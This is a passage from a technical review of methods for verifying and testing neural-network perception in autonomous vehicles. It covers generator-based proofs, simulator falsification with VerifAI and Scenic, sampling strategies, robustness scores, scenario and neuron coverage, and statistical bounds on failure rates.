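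One reason to treat these proofs cautiously is that Parameshwaran and Wang describe the steering commands as the simulator autopilot's, but their formula groups the images by the output of the network under test. If the network steered left on an image of a right-hand bend, the formula would put that image in the left group, where steering left counts as correct.

They also present a proof over the latent region as equivalent to a proof over the original images, which would require the decoder to reproduce every image exactly. They assume only that the network's output changes by no more than a small error ε when the decoder's copy replaces the original, and they aim for an ε of about 1% of the output. If the verifier proves that steering in the right-turn region is at least 0.001, and ε is 0.005, the network could still output −0.004, a left turn, on a real image. Parameshwaran and Wang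 could guard against this by requiring a margin of ε in every property, but the margin would be reliable only for images on which they had measured the error.

### Small generators and realistic ones

A verifier has to bound every layer of both the generator and the vision network, so researchers have used simple generators and small images.

| Study | Image | Latent variables | Generator | What was verified |
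|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16, grey | 2 | Four hidden layers of 256 neurons | Closed loop |
| Toledo and colleagues | 28 × 28, grey | 2 | One hidden layer of 24 neurons | Single images |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | 3,072 values | 4, in a narrow range | Convolutional or transformer | Closed loop |
| Parameshwaran and Wang | 80 × 64, grey | 8 | Convolutional | Single images |

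An image from the lane-keeping camera described earlier contains 7,200 times as many values as a runway image. A generator that produced realistic images of that size would need many more layers and latent variables, and the bounds would widen at each layer. But simplifying the generator removes details that a vision network might misread, such as a thin crack that resembles a lane marking. Toledo and colleagues had to limit their decoder to 24 hidden neurons so that all the verifiers could process it, even though it generated only images of clothes.

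Katz and colleagues checked that simplification hadn't changed the controller's behaviour much. The vision network made similar errors on real and generated images, and simulated taxiing from nine starting positions looked similar with both. Because these checks used samples, the link between the proof and the simulator's images depends on sampling, although the proof itself does not.

Current verifiers can handle larger generators if few inputs vary. In the 2026 competition, one group of 21 problems used networks that combine a generator, which draws a car at a requested distance, with a discriminator, which estimates the distance from the image. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million weights but only five inputs, each restricted to a small range. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 properties and found counterexamples to 12, which left one unsolved. Two established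 tools, NNV and CORA, proved none. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, gave two wrong answers, so sampling can be unreliable even with five inputs.

These problems test whether the discriminator's distance estimate matches the requested distance, and they don't include a driving network. A counterexample can mean either that the discriminator estimated the distance wrongly or that the generator drew the car in the wrong place. A generator error would undermine any proof that treats the requested state as the truth. If a generator draws a car at 10 m when asked for 12 m, a vision network that correctly estimates 10 m appears to be wrong by 2 m, while one that wrongly estimates 12 m passes.

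## Searching a simulator for failures

The proofs described so far needed small networks, small images or only a few varying inputs. For a full-size detector, an engineer can instead run the whole driving system in a simulator and search for conditions in which it violates a requirement. This search is called falsification, and it works with networks of any size because it only involves running them.

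### The search loop

Suppose that an engineer wants to know whether a camera-based emergency brake stops for a parked car in fog at dusk. The search repeats these steps:

1. Choose the parameters and their ranges, such as fog density from 0 to 100%, sun altitude from −10° to 30° and speed from 20 to 40 mph. (This step happens only once.)
2. Pick one value for each, such as 62%, 4° and 31 mph.
3. Build the scene in the simulator and render the first camera image.
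4. Run the detector and the brake controller on the image, move the car accordingly, and render the next image, until the car stops or crashes.
5. Compute a score for the run from the recorded distances.
6. Store the values and the score, and use them to pick the next values.

The VerifAI toolkit automates this loop. It takes parameter ranges from the engineer or from a Scenic program, and stores each failure as a row in an error table, with one column per parameter. Engineers can then look for values that the failures share.

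In one example in *VERIFAI*, a test car had to change lanes to get around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the test car was meant to start changing lanes 15 m from them. The search varied the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the test car. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car. Few testers would have thought to put an orange car behind the cones, but the search could find this failure only because someone had made colour a parameter.

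*A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) lists other uses of VerifAI, including debugging and retraining an aircraft taxiing system and testing a complete autopilot.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A plain pass or fail gives the search no direction as long as every run passes. The monitor therefore computes a robustness score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't. For the requirement that the distance d(t) to a pedestrian always stays above 2.5 m, the score is

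ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2.5).

If the distances during a run are 6.0, 4.1, 2.9 and 3.8 m, the score is 0.4 m. For the lane keeper, the score is 0.668 m minus the largest offset. The networks that Ghalan and colleagues trained in all four conditions passed in fog on both roads, scoring 0.56 m on the highway and 0.08 m on the arterial road. A search would look for failures near the arterial road run because its score is lower.

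When a requirement has two parts joined by "and", its score is the smaller of the two parts' scores. This can misdirect the search if the parts have different units. A margin of 1 m and a margin of 0.5 s become the numbers 1 and 0.5, so the search concentrates on the time limit even if the car is much closer to violating the distance limit. The engineer has to rescale the parts before the search starts.

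Combining requirements badly can also hide failures. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) simulated a car that had to keep 5 m away from each of five other vehicles at a junction. When only a violation of all five requirements counted as a failure, the search found no failures. When they scored the five requirements separately and ranked them by priority, a different search method found violations of all five.

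Robustness guides a search best when it changes gradually, but perception errors can make it jump. In Dreossi and colleagues' emergency-braking study, moving the lead car from the middle of the road to one side raised the robustness score from −23.9 to 9.1, because the classifier then recognised it. A run that avoids a crash by 9 m therefore doesn't show that a nearby scenario ends in one. Adding the detector's confidence to the score can help, since confidence sometimes falls before the detector loses the object.

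### Choosing the next scene

The simplest sampler picks every value at random. If 1% of the parameter space leads to failure, 100 random runs have a 37% chance of finding no failures. This chance doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so random sampling is a useful baseline.

A grid search runs the simulator on every combination of a few fixed values for each parameter, so each added parameter multiplies the number of runs. Ten values for each of five parameters would require 100,000 runs, or about 69 days at a minute per run. Three values for each would require only 243 runs, but those runs would test only three fog densities, whereas 243 runs with randomly chosen values would test 243 densities.

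Low-discrepancy sequences spread their points more evenly than random sampling and don't need a fixed grid. To get the i-th value of a Halton sequence, the program writes i in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100, which become 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each parameter gets its own prime. With many parameters, some of the primes are large, and the early values for those parameters are correlated. The tenth and eleventh primes are 29 and 31, so in the first 28 points those two parameters have the values i/29 and i/31, which rise together. If the parameters are fog and rain, the first 28 runs never combine thick fog with light rain.

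Active samplers use earlier scores to choose which scene to run next. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score for untried parameter values and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the scene where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. Cross-entropy sampling starts from a broad distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the values that gave the worst runs. VerifAI's version divides each parameter's range into buckets and draws more often from those that produced failures.

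Cross-entropy sampling tends to find the same failure again and again. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore added a multi-armed bandit sampler, which also favours buckets with few runs. After t runs in total, of which n fell in a given bucket, it computes

Q = (share of failures in the bucket) + √(2 ln t / n)

and draws from the bucket with the highest Q. Suppose that after 100 runs, thick fog has failed in 8 of 20 runs and thin fog in none of 4. Their values of Q are 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08 and 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the sampler tries thin fog next.

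Both bucket methods count failures separately for each parameter. If the car fails in thick fog under a high sun, and in thin fog under a low sun, every bucket may look equally dangerous, and the counts then can't guide the sampling. Whether the landing aircraft was safe depended on such a combination of light and sun angle.

Adaptive stress testing chooses an action at every time step instead of fixing all values at the start. For example, it might choose when a pedestrian hesitates, or in which frames a detector misses her. It uses reinforcement learning or tree search, and rewards failures that are likely under a given probability model. This steers the search away from implausible failures, such as a pedestrian leaping at 30 mph into the car's path.

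| Sampler | Worth using when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The engineer needs a failure rate | Slow to find rare failures |
| Grid | Two or three parameters need a complete map | The number of runs multiplies |
| Halton | The engineer wants even coverage of a few parameters | Ignores earlier results |
| Bayesian optimisation | Runs are expensive and the score is smooth | Jumps in the score mislead its model |
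| Cross-entropy | Runs are cheap and failures lie close together | Finds many similar failures |
| Multi-armed bandit | The engineer wants different kinds of failure | Misses some combinations |
| Adaptive stress testing | Failure depends on a sequence of events | Needs many runs and a probability model |

Viswanadha and colleagues compared three of these samplers on seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, with 30 minutes for each. Cross-entropy found the most failures and Halton the fewest. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy, but they were more varied. Running five simulations in parallel produced about three to five times as many runs in the same time, which may matter as much as the choice of sampler.

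*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) lists several other methods, such as hill climbing and simulated annealing. No method is best for every system. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) ran four search algorithms on a set of systems with AI controllers. On one system, the algorithms found a failure in 3, 1, 25 and 1 of 30 attempts. Each algorithm also found no failures in at least one system where another algorithm did.

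### Searching only where a perception error matters

Closed-loop runs are slow, and many perception errors don't affect the car's safety. Dreossi and colleagues reduce the work by first finding the situations in which an error could cause a crash. Their emergency brake uses radar for obstacles up to 30 m away. Beyond that, a camera and an image classifier have to raise the alarm. The search has four steps:

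1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and simulate starting speeds up to 40 mph and starting distances up to 60 m. Some of these starts end in a crash anyway, because the car is too fast or too close.
2. Repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe in step 1 but lead to a crash in step 2. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty. Search for images of obstacles at those distances that the real classifier gets wrong.
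4. Run the closed-loop simulation with those images to see whether the car crashes.

The first two steps need no images, and the image search doesn't need the vehicle simulation. The method assumes that a classifier that is sometimes right does no worse than one that is always wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a simple brake but may not hold for software that reacts badly to flickering detections.

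For the image search, they placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested 1,000 such pictures on AlexNet, an early image classifier. It often missed cars in the middle of the road but recognised those in either lane. The closed-loop runs then separated harmful errors from harmless ones:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness | Result of the missed detection |
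|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 | Crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 | No crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 | No crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 | No crash |

At 25 mph, the same kind of error causes a crash from 40 m but not from 45 m. Inception-v3, a later classifier, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this had no effect because the system relied on radar at that distance.

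The pictures were simple, and Dreossi and colleagues had to specify by hand how a position in the picture corresponds to a distance in metres. In a second study, they used a driving simulator in which the car had to brake for cows. The classifier labelled 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

### Taking simulated failures to a test track

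*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tests whether failures found in simulation also occur with a real car. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. The simulation used a detailed digital copy of a test track in California.

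Researchers drew 1,294 test cases at random from a Scenic program, and in 2% of them the simulated car came within 2.5 m of a pedestrian. They then chose seven cases and ran them on a track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
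| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was useful for choosing the tests. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. If failures were as rare on the track as in simulation, testers who picked cases at random would need about 50 runs, or 8 to 12 hours, to see one.

The study is weaker evidence about perception. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe runs, they attributed four to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and only one to perception. That run was the collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Apollo's obstacle detection also used a laser scanner (LiDAR), so the study doesn't show whether a camera network that fails on rendered images will fail on real ones.

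The safety score was also flawed because it measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but only 0.95 m from the side. The only collision had a minimum distance of 2.06 m, while two runs without a collision had minimums of 1.94 and 1.58 m, so the collision ranked as the third-worst run by robustness. Measuring from the car's surface would have avoided this, and Fremont and colleagues planned to do so.

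### Testing every combination of weather

The oracle can use the wrong rule for passing a run even when the simulator supplies the true positions, as a large campaign by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology illustrates.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors processed its camera images. The detectors didn't control the car. The first set of tests used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, and four levels of obstruction, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 added more extreme weather and more obstructions, such as trees and graffiti. The car needed 25.55 m to stop on a dry road, so a scenario passed if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign and didn't fall below 0.75 afterwards.

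Fog and darkness had a larger effect than the other weather settings. Obstruction could cause failure even in clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 m and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 m away.

The rule for passing used the same stopping distance in all weather. By the study's own formula, a car with a one-second reaction time needs 25.8 m to stop on dry asphalt but 50.7 m on wet. Detectors that recognise the sign at 30 m in heavy rain would pass, although the car could not stop in time. Averaging the detectors' confidence causes the opposite error. If four of them are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the scenario fails.

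A grid this coarse also leaves gaps. In the first set, the sun was 10° below the horizon or about 23° or 57° above it, so no test had the sun just above the horizon, where glare is worst. The second set did include a sun 10° above the horizon. Testing ten levels of each weather setting would have required 400,000 scenarios. The study calls this growth a fundamental limitation and suggests random sampling or a directed search instead.

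Two drives with a real car and a human driver showed similar problems. In both, a person partly blocked the sign. At 25 mph, all five detectors still missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 m. At 10 mph, average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 m away, then recovered. Late and unstable detection evidently happens outside the simulator too, but two drives can't confirm which weather is worst.

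The 25 mph drive also shows a weakness in using disagreement between networks as an oracle, as DeepXplore does. All five detectors missed the stop sign, so a check for disagreement would not have caught the error.

### Image tests and driving tests can disagree

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of image change from earlier research and tested 32 of them at five strengths. They used one network that labelled every pixel of recorded scenes as road, car and so on, and another, DAVE-2, that drove a car in two simulators and was trained separately for each. For each kind of change, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each strength, or 50 drives per simulator. It completed all the roads when the images were unchanged.

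| Change to the image | Labelling score (0.66 without change) | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |

Snow hardly affected the labelling but stopped most of the drives in one simulator. Poisson noise, a kind of sensor graininess, did the reverse. But the labelling and the driving used different networks and different images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of closing the loop. Ul Haq and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of that effect because they tested the same networks both ways. The difference between the two simulators is more informative, because an engineer who tested snow only in the Donkey Car simulator would have concluded that it was almost harmless.

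Not every failed drive was dangerous, because a drive also failed if it took longer than 200 seconds. With Gaussian noise in the Udacity simulator, five of the seven failures were slow drives rather than departures from the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues set the maximum strengths by eye, stopping just before they could no longer understand the scene. Hu and colleagues' experiments with human participants offer a more reliable limit.

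A shadow or crack in the road can look like a lane marking. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models 14 such illusions in CARLA, including tyre marks, road repairs, fence shadows and reflections on wet asphalt. The benchmark has 94 scenes and 90,292 images. The accuracy of seven lane detectors fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and by 19 points at the highest severity. Shadows had the largest effect, at 7.2 points.

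The effect on driving was much larger. In tests across eight scenes, LMDrive, which drives with the help of a vision-language model, strayed more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without them. LMDrive isn't one of the seven lane detectors, so this is not a direct comparison either. The difference between the oracles could also explain part of the gap. The image test counts a lane point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one. In images 1,280 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, 20 pixels correspond to about 0.6 m at a distance of 20 m. A detector can therefore get a perfect score with errors about twice as large as the driving test allows.

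Zhang and colleagues also report real-world results, but the vehicles were small robots on a tabletop course. One robot, which moved at 0.2 m/s, completed 80% of its runs without illusions and 22.5% with them. The other completed 57.5% without them and 10% with them. These tests used real cameras and shadows, but at a much smaller scale and lower speed than on a road.

### When the same test gives different results

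A search relies on a scene's score depending on its parameters. Fremont and colleagues tested this by running the same simulation five times for each of four track runs. The simulator was deterministic, but the paths differed. The Skorokhod distance, which combines the largest deviations in position (in metres) and timing (in seconds), averaged 1.1 to 3.7 between repeats of the same simulation and 5 to 11 between simulation and track. Fremont and colleagues attribute the variation between repeats to either Apollo or its connection to the simulator, which doesn't keep the two programs synchronized.

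If the simulator doesn't wait for the driving software, a slow computer makes the car react late. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded zoom blur for this reason. Computing it took 96 milliseconds per image, but one of their simulators produces an image every 33 milliseconds, so the delay might have caused a crash rather than the blur. Running several simulators on one computer could cause similar delays.

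Randomness in the simulator can also mislead the search. Suppose that a car clears a pedestrian by 1 m on average in every scene, with a random variation between runs of 0.5 m (standard deviation). In 1,000 runs, about 23 will show a violation, and the search will then concentrate on scenes that are no more dangerous than the rest. If the engineer repeats one of those 23 runs, it will almost certainly pass. Tree search also depends on reaching the same situation each time it replays the beginning of a run, which randomness can prevent.

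Engineers can remove some of this variation by making the simulator wait for the driving software and by fixing the seeds of all random number generators. They should rerun each reported failure several times and record how often it recurs. Even a failure that recurs in one run out of ten may be genuine, because if the variation comes from the driving software, the real car probably has it too.

### What a search without failures shows

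A directed search that finds no failure proves only that the scenes it ran were safe. It also gives some informal confidence, especially if the same search quickly finds faults that engineers planted in the software. But the four algorithms in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* often missed failures that another algorithm found, so even many runs of one method without a failure can't rule one out.

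A statistical claim needs runs drawn independently from a stated distribution. Fremont and colleagues drew their 1,294 cases from such a distribution, and 2% failed. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 2.9% for the failure rate at that junction, in that simulator and over those ranges of pedestrian behaviour. Random runs that produce no failures still give an upper limit on the failure rate, which falls as the number of runs grows. Viswanadha and colleagues computed confidence intervals only for their Halton runs, which they treated as an approximation to random sampling, and not for the active samplers.

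Directed sampling distorts the failure rate because it deliberately visits dangerous scenes more often. Suppose that fog occurs on 2% of drives but a search spends half of its 1,000 runs there:

| Condition | Share of real drives | Runs | Failures | Weight per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2% | 500 | 100 | 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 |
| Clear | 98% | 500 | 5 | 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 |

The raw failure rate is 105/1,000, or 10.5%. To correct it, the engineer multiplies each failure by its weight, which is the probability of the scene in real driving divided by its probability in the search. The corrected rate is (100 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96)/1,000, or about 1.4%. The five failures in clear weather account for 71% of that figure, and one more or one fewer would change it by about 0.2 percentage points.

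Reweighting works only if the search records the probability of each scene it draws and every scene that could fail has some chance of being drawn. Cross-entropy sampling can meet both conditions because it draws at random from a known distribution. The bandit sampler always takes the bucket with the highest Q, so the other buckets have no chance of being drawn at that step. Bayesian optimisation usually picks its next scene deterministically too. With these two samplers, engineers can search for faults, then estimate the failure rate from a separate set of random runs. If they repair the software in between, the random runs have to use the repaired version.

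## Measuring how much of the operating conditions a test suite covers

A test suite that finds no failures is reassuring only if it covers enough of the conditions the car will drive in. Coverage is the share of a defined space of situations that the tests include. To compute it, an engineer needs a list of what can vary, a division of the space into cells, and a reason to believe that one test in a cell represents the whole cell.

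### What can go wrong with a coverage figure

A test suite can cover 100% of the listed operating conditions and still miss one that the list leaves out, such as worn lane markings. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports the view that nobody can fully specify perception, so testing it is generally incomplete.

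The cells can also be too wide. If "low sun" means anything from 0° to 30° above the horizon, a single test at 25° covers the cell, even though glare at 5° remains untested. Narrower cells reduce this problem but multiply the number of tests needed.

The belief that one test represents its whole cell is hardest to justify for a neural network. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, call it a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that every situation in a cell triggers the same faulty behaviour. In ordinary software, a programmer may have written one rule for all speeds below 30 mph, so a test at 20 mph is evidence of how the software behaves at 25 mph. A network has no such rule. The network that steered towards the guardrail in the DeepXplore test had turned correctly on a slightly brighter version of the same image, and almost any division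 into cells would put both images in the same cell. If a network fails on 10% of the images in a cell, a test on one randomly chosen image has a 90% chance of passing.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose an engineer describes scenes by eight attributes, such as sun height, rain and the state of the lane markings, with four values each. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, too many to test in most simulators. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes appears in some test. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, or 448 value pairs in total. One test covers 28 of them, so full pairwise coverage takes at least 448/28 = 16 tests.

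Sixteen tests are not enough. With 16, no value pair could appear twice, and each value would appear in exactly four tests. Any one test would then share each of its eight values with three other tests. Since no two tests could share two values, these would have to be 24 different tests, but only 15 others exist. A suite of 28 tests is enough. Sixteen tests can cover all the pairs among five attributes, and the remaining three attributes can copy the values of the first three. The other 12 tests cover the pairs in which a copy differs from its original.

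A failure that needs three attributes together can escape such a suite. Suppose that a lane keeper fails only when a low sun reflects off a wet road and the lane markings are worn. The suite might contain these tests:

| Sun | Road | Lane markings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wet | Fresh | Pass |
| Low | Dry | Worn | Pass |
| High | Wet | Worn | Pass |

All three dangerous pairs appear, so pairwise coverage can be 100% even if no test contains the combination that causes the failure. There are 56 × 64 = 3,584 value triples, and 28 tests can cover at most 1,568 of them, or 44%. Random testing is only slightly worse at covering triples, since 28 random tests have a 36% chance of including any given one. They have an 84% chance of including any given pair, which the pairwise suite always includes. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests.

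### Giving important conditions more tests

Pairwise coverage gives a clear day and a rainy night equal weight. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) defines weighted k-projection coverage, which lets engineers assign a different weight to each attribute value. For every choice of k attributes, each combination of their values requires a number of tests equal to the product of the values' weights, regardless of the other attributes. Tests beyond that number do not increase that combination's coverage.

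The following example has only two attributes, and k is 2. Clear weather and daytime have a weight of 1, while rain and night have a weight of 2.

| Condition | Tests required | Tests run | Tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Clear night | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rainy day | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rainy night | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The suite earns 4 of the 9 required tests, so its coverage is 44%. Without weights it would be 100%.

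With 20 attributes of three values each and all weights equal to 1, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. The paper's figure of 10,260 triples is an arithmetic error. For a fixed k, the number of tests needed grows polynomially with the number of attributes, while the number of full combinations grows exponentially.

Constraints between attributes make coverage harder to compute. A car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, for example, so that combination shouldn't count as a gap. For full combinations, the program has to count all the scenes that the constraints allow. Cheng and colleagues show that this problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For k-projection, the program only has to decide whether each small combination is possible. This problem is in NP, the class of problems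 whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. Without constraints, the calculation takes polynomial time.

Choosing the fewest extra tests is easy when k is 1. When k is 3, even deciding whether one new test can raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard. Cheng and colleagues therefore use an integer-programming solver to find the single test that adds the most coverage, add it, and repeat. In a CARLA example with six attributes and 72 possible scenes, they started with five images and needed six more to cover all 69 possible pairs. They did not measure whether the new images exposed any faults in a detector.

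### Situations, scenario trees and scene graphs

Hawkins and Alexander did measure faults, planting seven in a simple simulated car with hand-written driving rules. The car had to find a target on a map of roads, junctions and obstacles. They divided each of three distances, such as the one from the start to the target, into six levels, giving 6³ = 216 cells. One generator ran a map only if the map filled an empty cell, while another ran every random map it made. In the same computing time, the first covered about 80% of the cells and the second 36%.

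The maps chosen for coverage and the random maps both exposed all seven planted faults. A map chosen for coverage exposed 5.05 faults on average, compared with 4.50 for a random map. In further experiments, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in the share of runs that found a fault (r² = 0.17). Any advantage from coverage was hard to detect because Hawkins and Alexander had picked faults that were easy to trigger, and about a third of runs had an accident even without a planted fault. Coverage helped most with the two faults that occurred only during overtaking, probably because the maps chosen for coverage had longer routes.

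Coverage may correlate better with failures if the cells reflect what can affect the car. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle can physically go, so that only the reachable surroundings define a situation. It reports a strong positive correlation between this coverage and the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) reports a strong correlation between its measures of test adequacy and the bugs found in simulated driving. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more failures, so such a correlation is most convincing among suites of equal size.

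A list of attributes also doesn't show that some features make sense only alongside others. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges features in a tree, so that a lane change, for example, can occur only on a multi-lane road. Logical formulas are used to identify which features a recorded drive contains. A stretch counts as a junction if the car's road belongs to a junction in at least 80% of the recorded moments. Each permitted combination of features is a scenario class.

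Researchers simulated 100 five-minute drives in CARLA and analysed each drive from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which produced 1,104 hours of data in 113,767 segments. The data covered every class of road layout but only 26% of the classes in the full tree, leaving 3,702 unseen. In a smaller tree of roads and traffic, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of the segments. More driving of the same kind would mostly repeat those classes.

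Schallau and colleagues also list pairs of features that never occurred together, such as overtaking and a red light, to make thousands of coverage gaps easier to read. Someone still has to decide whether each missing pair is rare, absent from the simulator or impossible. The study measured which situations occurred but did not test a perception component.

Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *S3C*, base their cells on scene graphs to separate inputs that lead to different behaviour. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines a scene graph as having a node for each object and an edge for each spatial relationship between objects. A graph might record that a pedestrian is near the car and to its left. Scenes with the same graph can share a cell even if their pixels differ completely. This suits questions about traffic, but a graph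 of objects and positions doesn't record light or weather, so an engineer has to cover those separately.

Classifying real recordings by hand is slow. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to label 68 types of traffic conflict, such as one car turning across another's path, using features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed. The dataset contained 90,000 real scenes, most labelled by a larger vision-language model. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

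The study measured labelling accuracy, not fault discovery. SCOUT reached an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 would mean no missed conflicts and no false ones, and the larger model reached 0.84. The reference labels, described as human, came mostly from an automated tool. Labelling errors affect coverage more than the F1 score reflects, because one false label is enough to make an empty cell count as covered. SCOUT also depends on features from the perception software, so a pedestrian that the software misses may also be missing from the coverage figure.

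### Measuring coverage inside the network

Neuron coverage measures how much of the network a test suite exercises, rather than how much of the operating conditions it covers. DeepXplore introduced the measure and defined it as the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Finer versions split each neuron's output range into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. The hope is that tests that exercise more of the network also expose more of its faults, as tests that run more of an ordinary program's code often do.

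The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl selected tests by several coverage measures for nine networks, three of which predict steering angles. Coverage generally rose with the number of failures found. But on handwritten digits and small photographs, no measure based purely on the network's structure was meaningfully better than random selection.

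On the steering networks, about 16 to 35% of the tests selected using the finer neuron measures exposed a failure, compared with 16 to 17% of randomly selected tests. Byun and colleagues got better results by selecting tests to cover the input space. They used the encoder of a VAE to compress each image to seven latent values, and divided each value's range into five or six parts. With six parts, 40 to 65% of the selected tests exposed a failure. The selected tests also matched the training data's mix of steering angles more closely than randomly selected tests did.

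Neuron coverage also depends on details unrelated to the tests. Some networks use neurons whose output is always above zero, so a single image gives nearly 100% coverage when the threshold is zero. An equally accurate network with different neurons might score far lower on the same image.

Researchers also disagree about whether neuron coverage measures diversity. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. They expected 10,000 different photographs to score higher than 10,000 noisy copies made from only 100, and reported that NLC outperformed earlier measures in such comparisons. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the measure and the comparison.

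Adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the original tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop adding tests.

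Kim and colleagues' other experiments show that coverage does not always track fault finding or diversity. They made 101 faulty versions of a network and tested them on ordinary photographs and on slightly altered ones that the original network still classified in the same way. Altered images of this kind should rank below ordinary ones by Yuan and colleagues' reasoning, but they exposed 46 of the faulty versions, compared with 44 for the ordinary images. Kim and colleagues also found that noisy copies of 100 images can be nearly as diverse as the full set when diversity is measured through the network. They cite earlier work by Harel and colleagues in which raising neuron coverage made the images less natural and sometimes exposed fewer faults.

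The usefulness of neuron coverage is still unsettled. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists five studies that relate coverage to error detection, but only one that correlates it with a direct measure of input diversity. Neuron coverage may still help a tester choose the next image, but it is weak evidence about an operational design domain (ODD) because a neuron doesn't correspond to any particular road, lighting or weather condition.

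### What a run without failures proves

A statistical argument needs no cells. Suppose that a component fails in a share p of all drives. The probability that n independent drives contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n drives without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 drives, the limit is 1%. If one of the n drives fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

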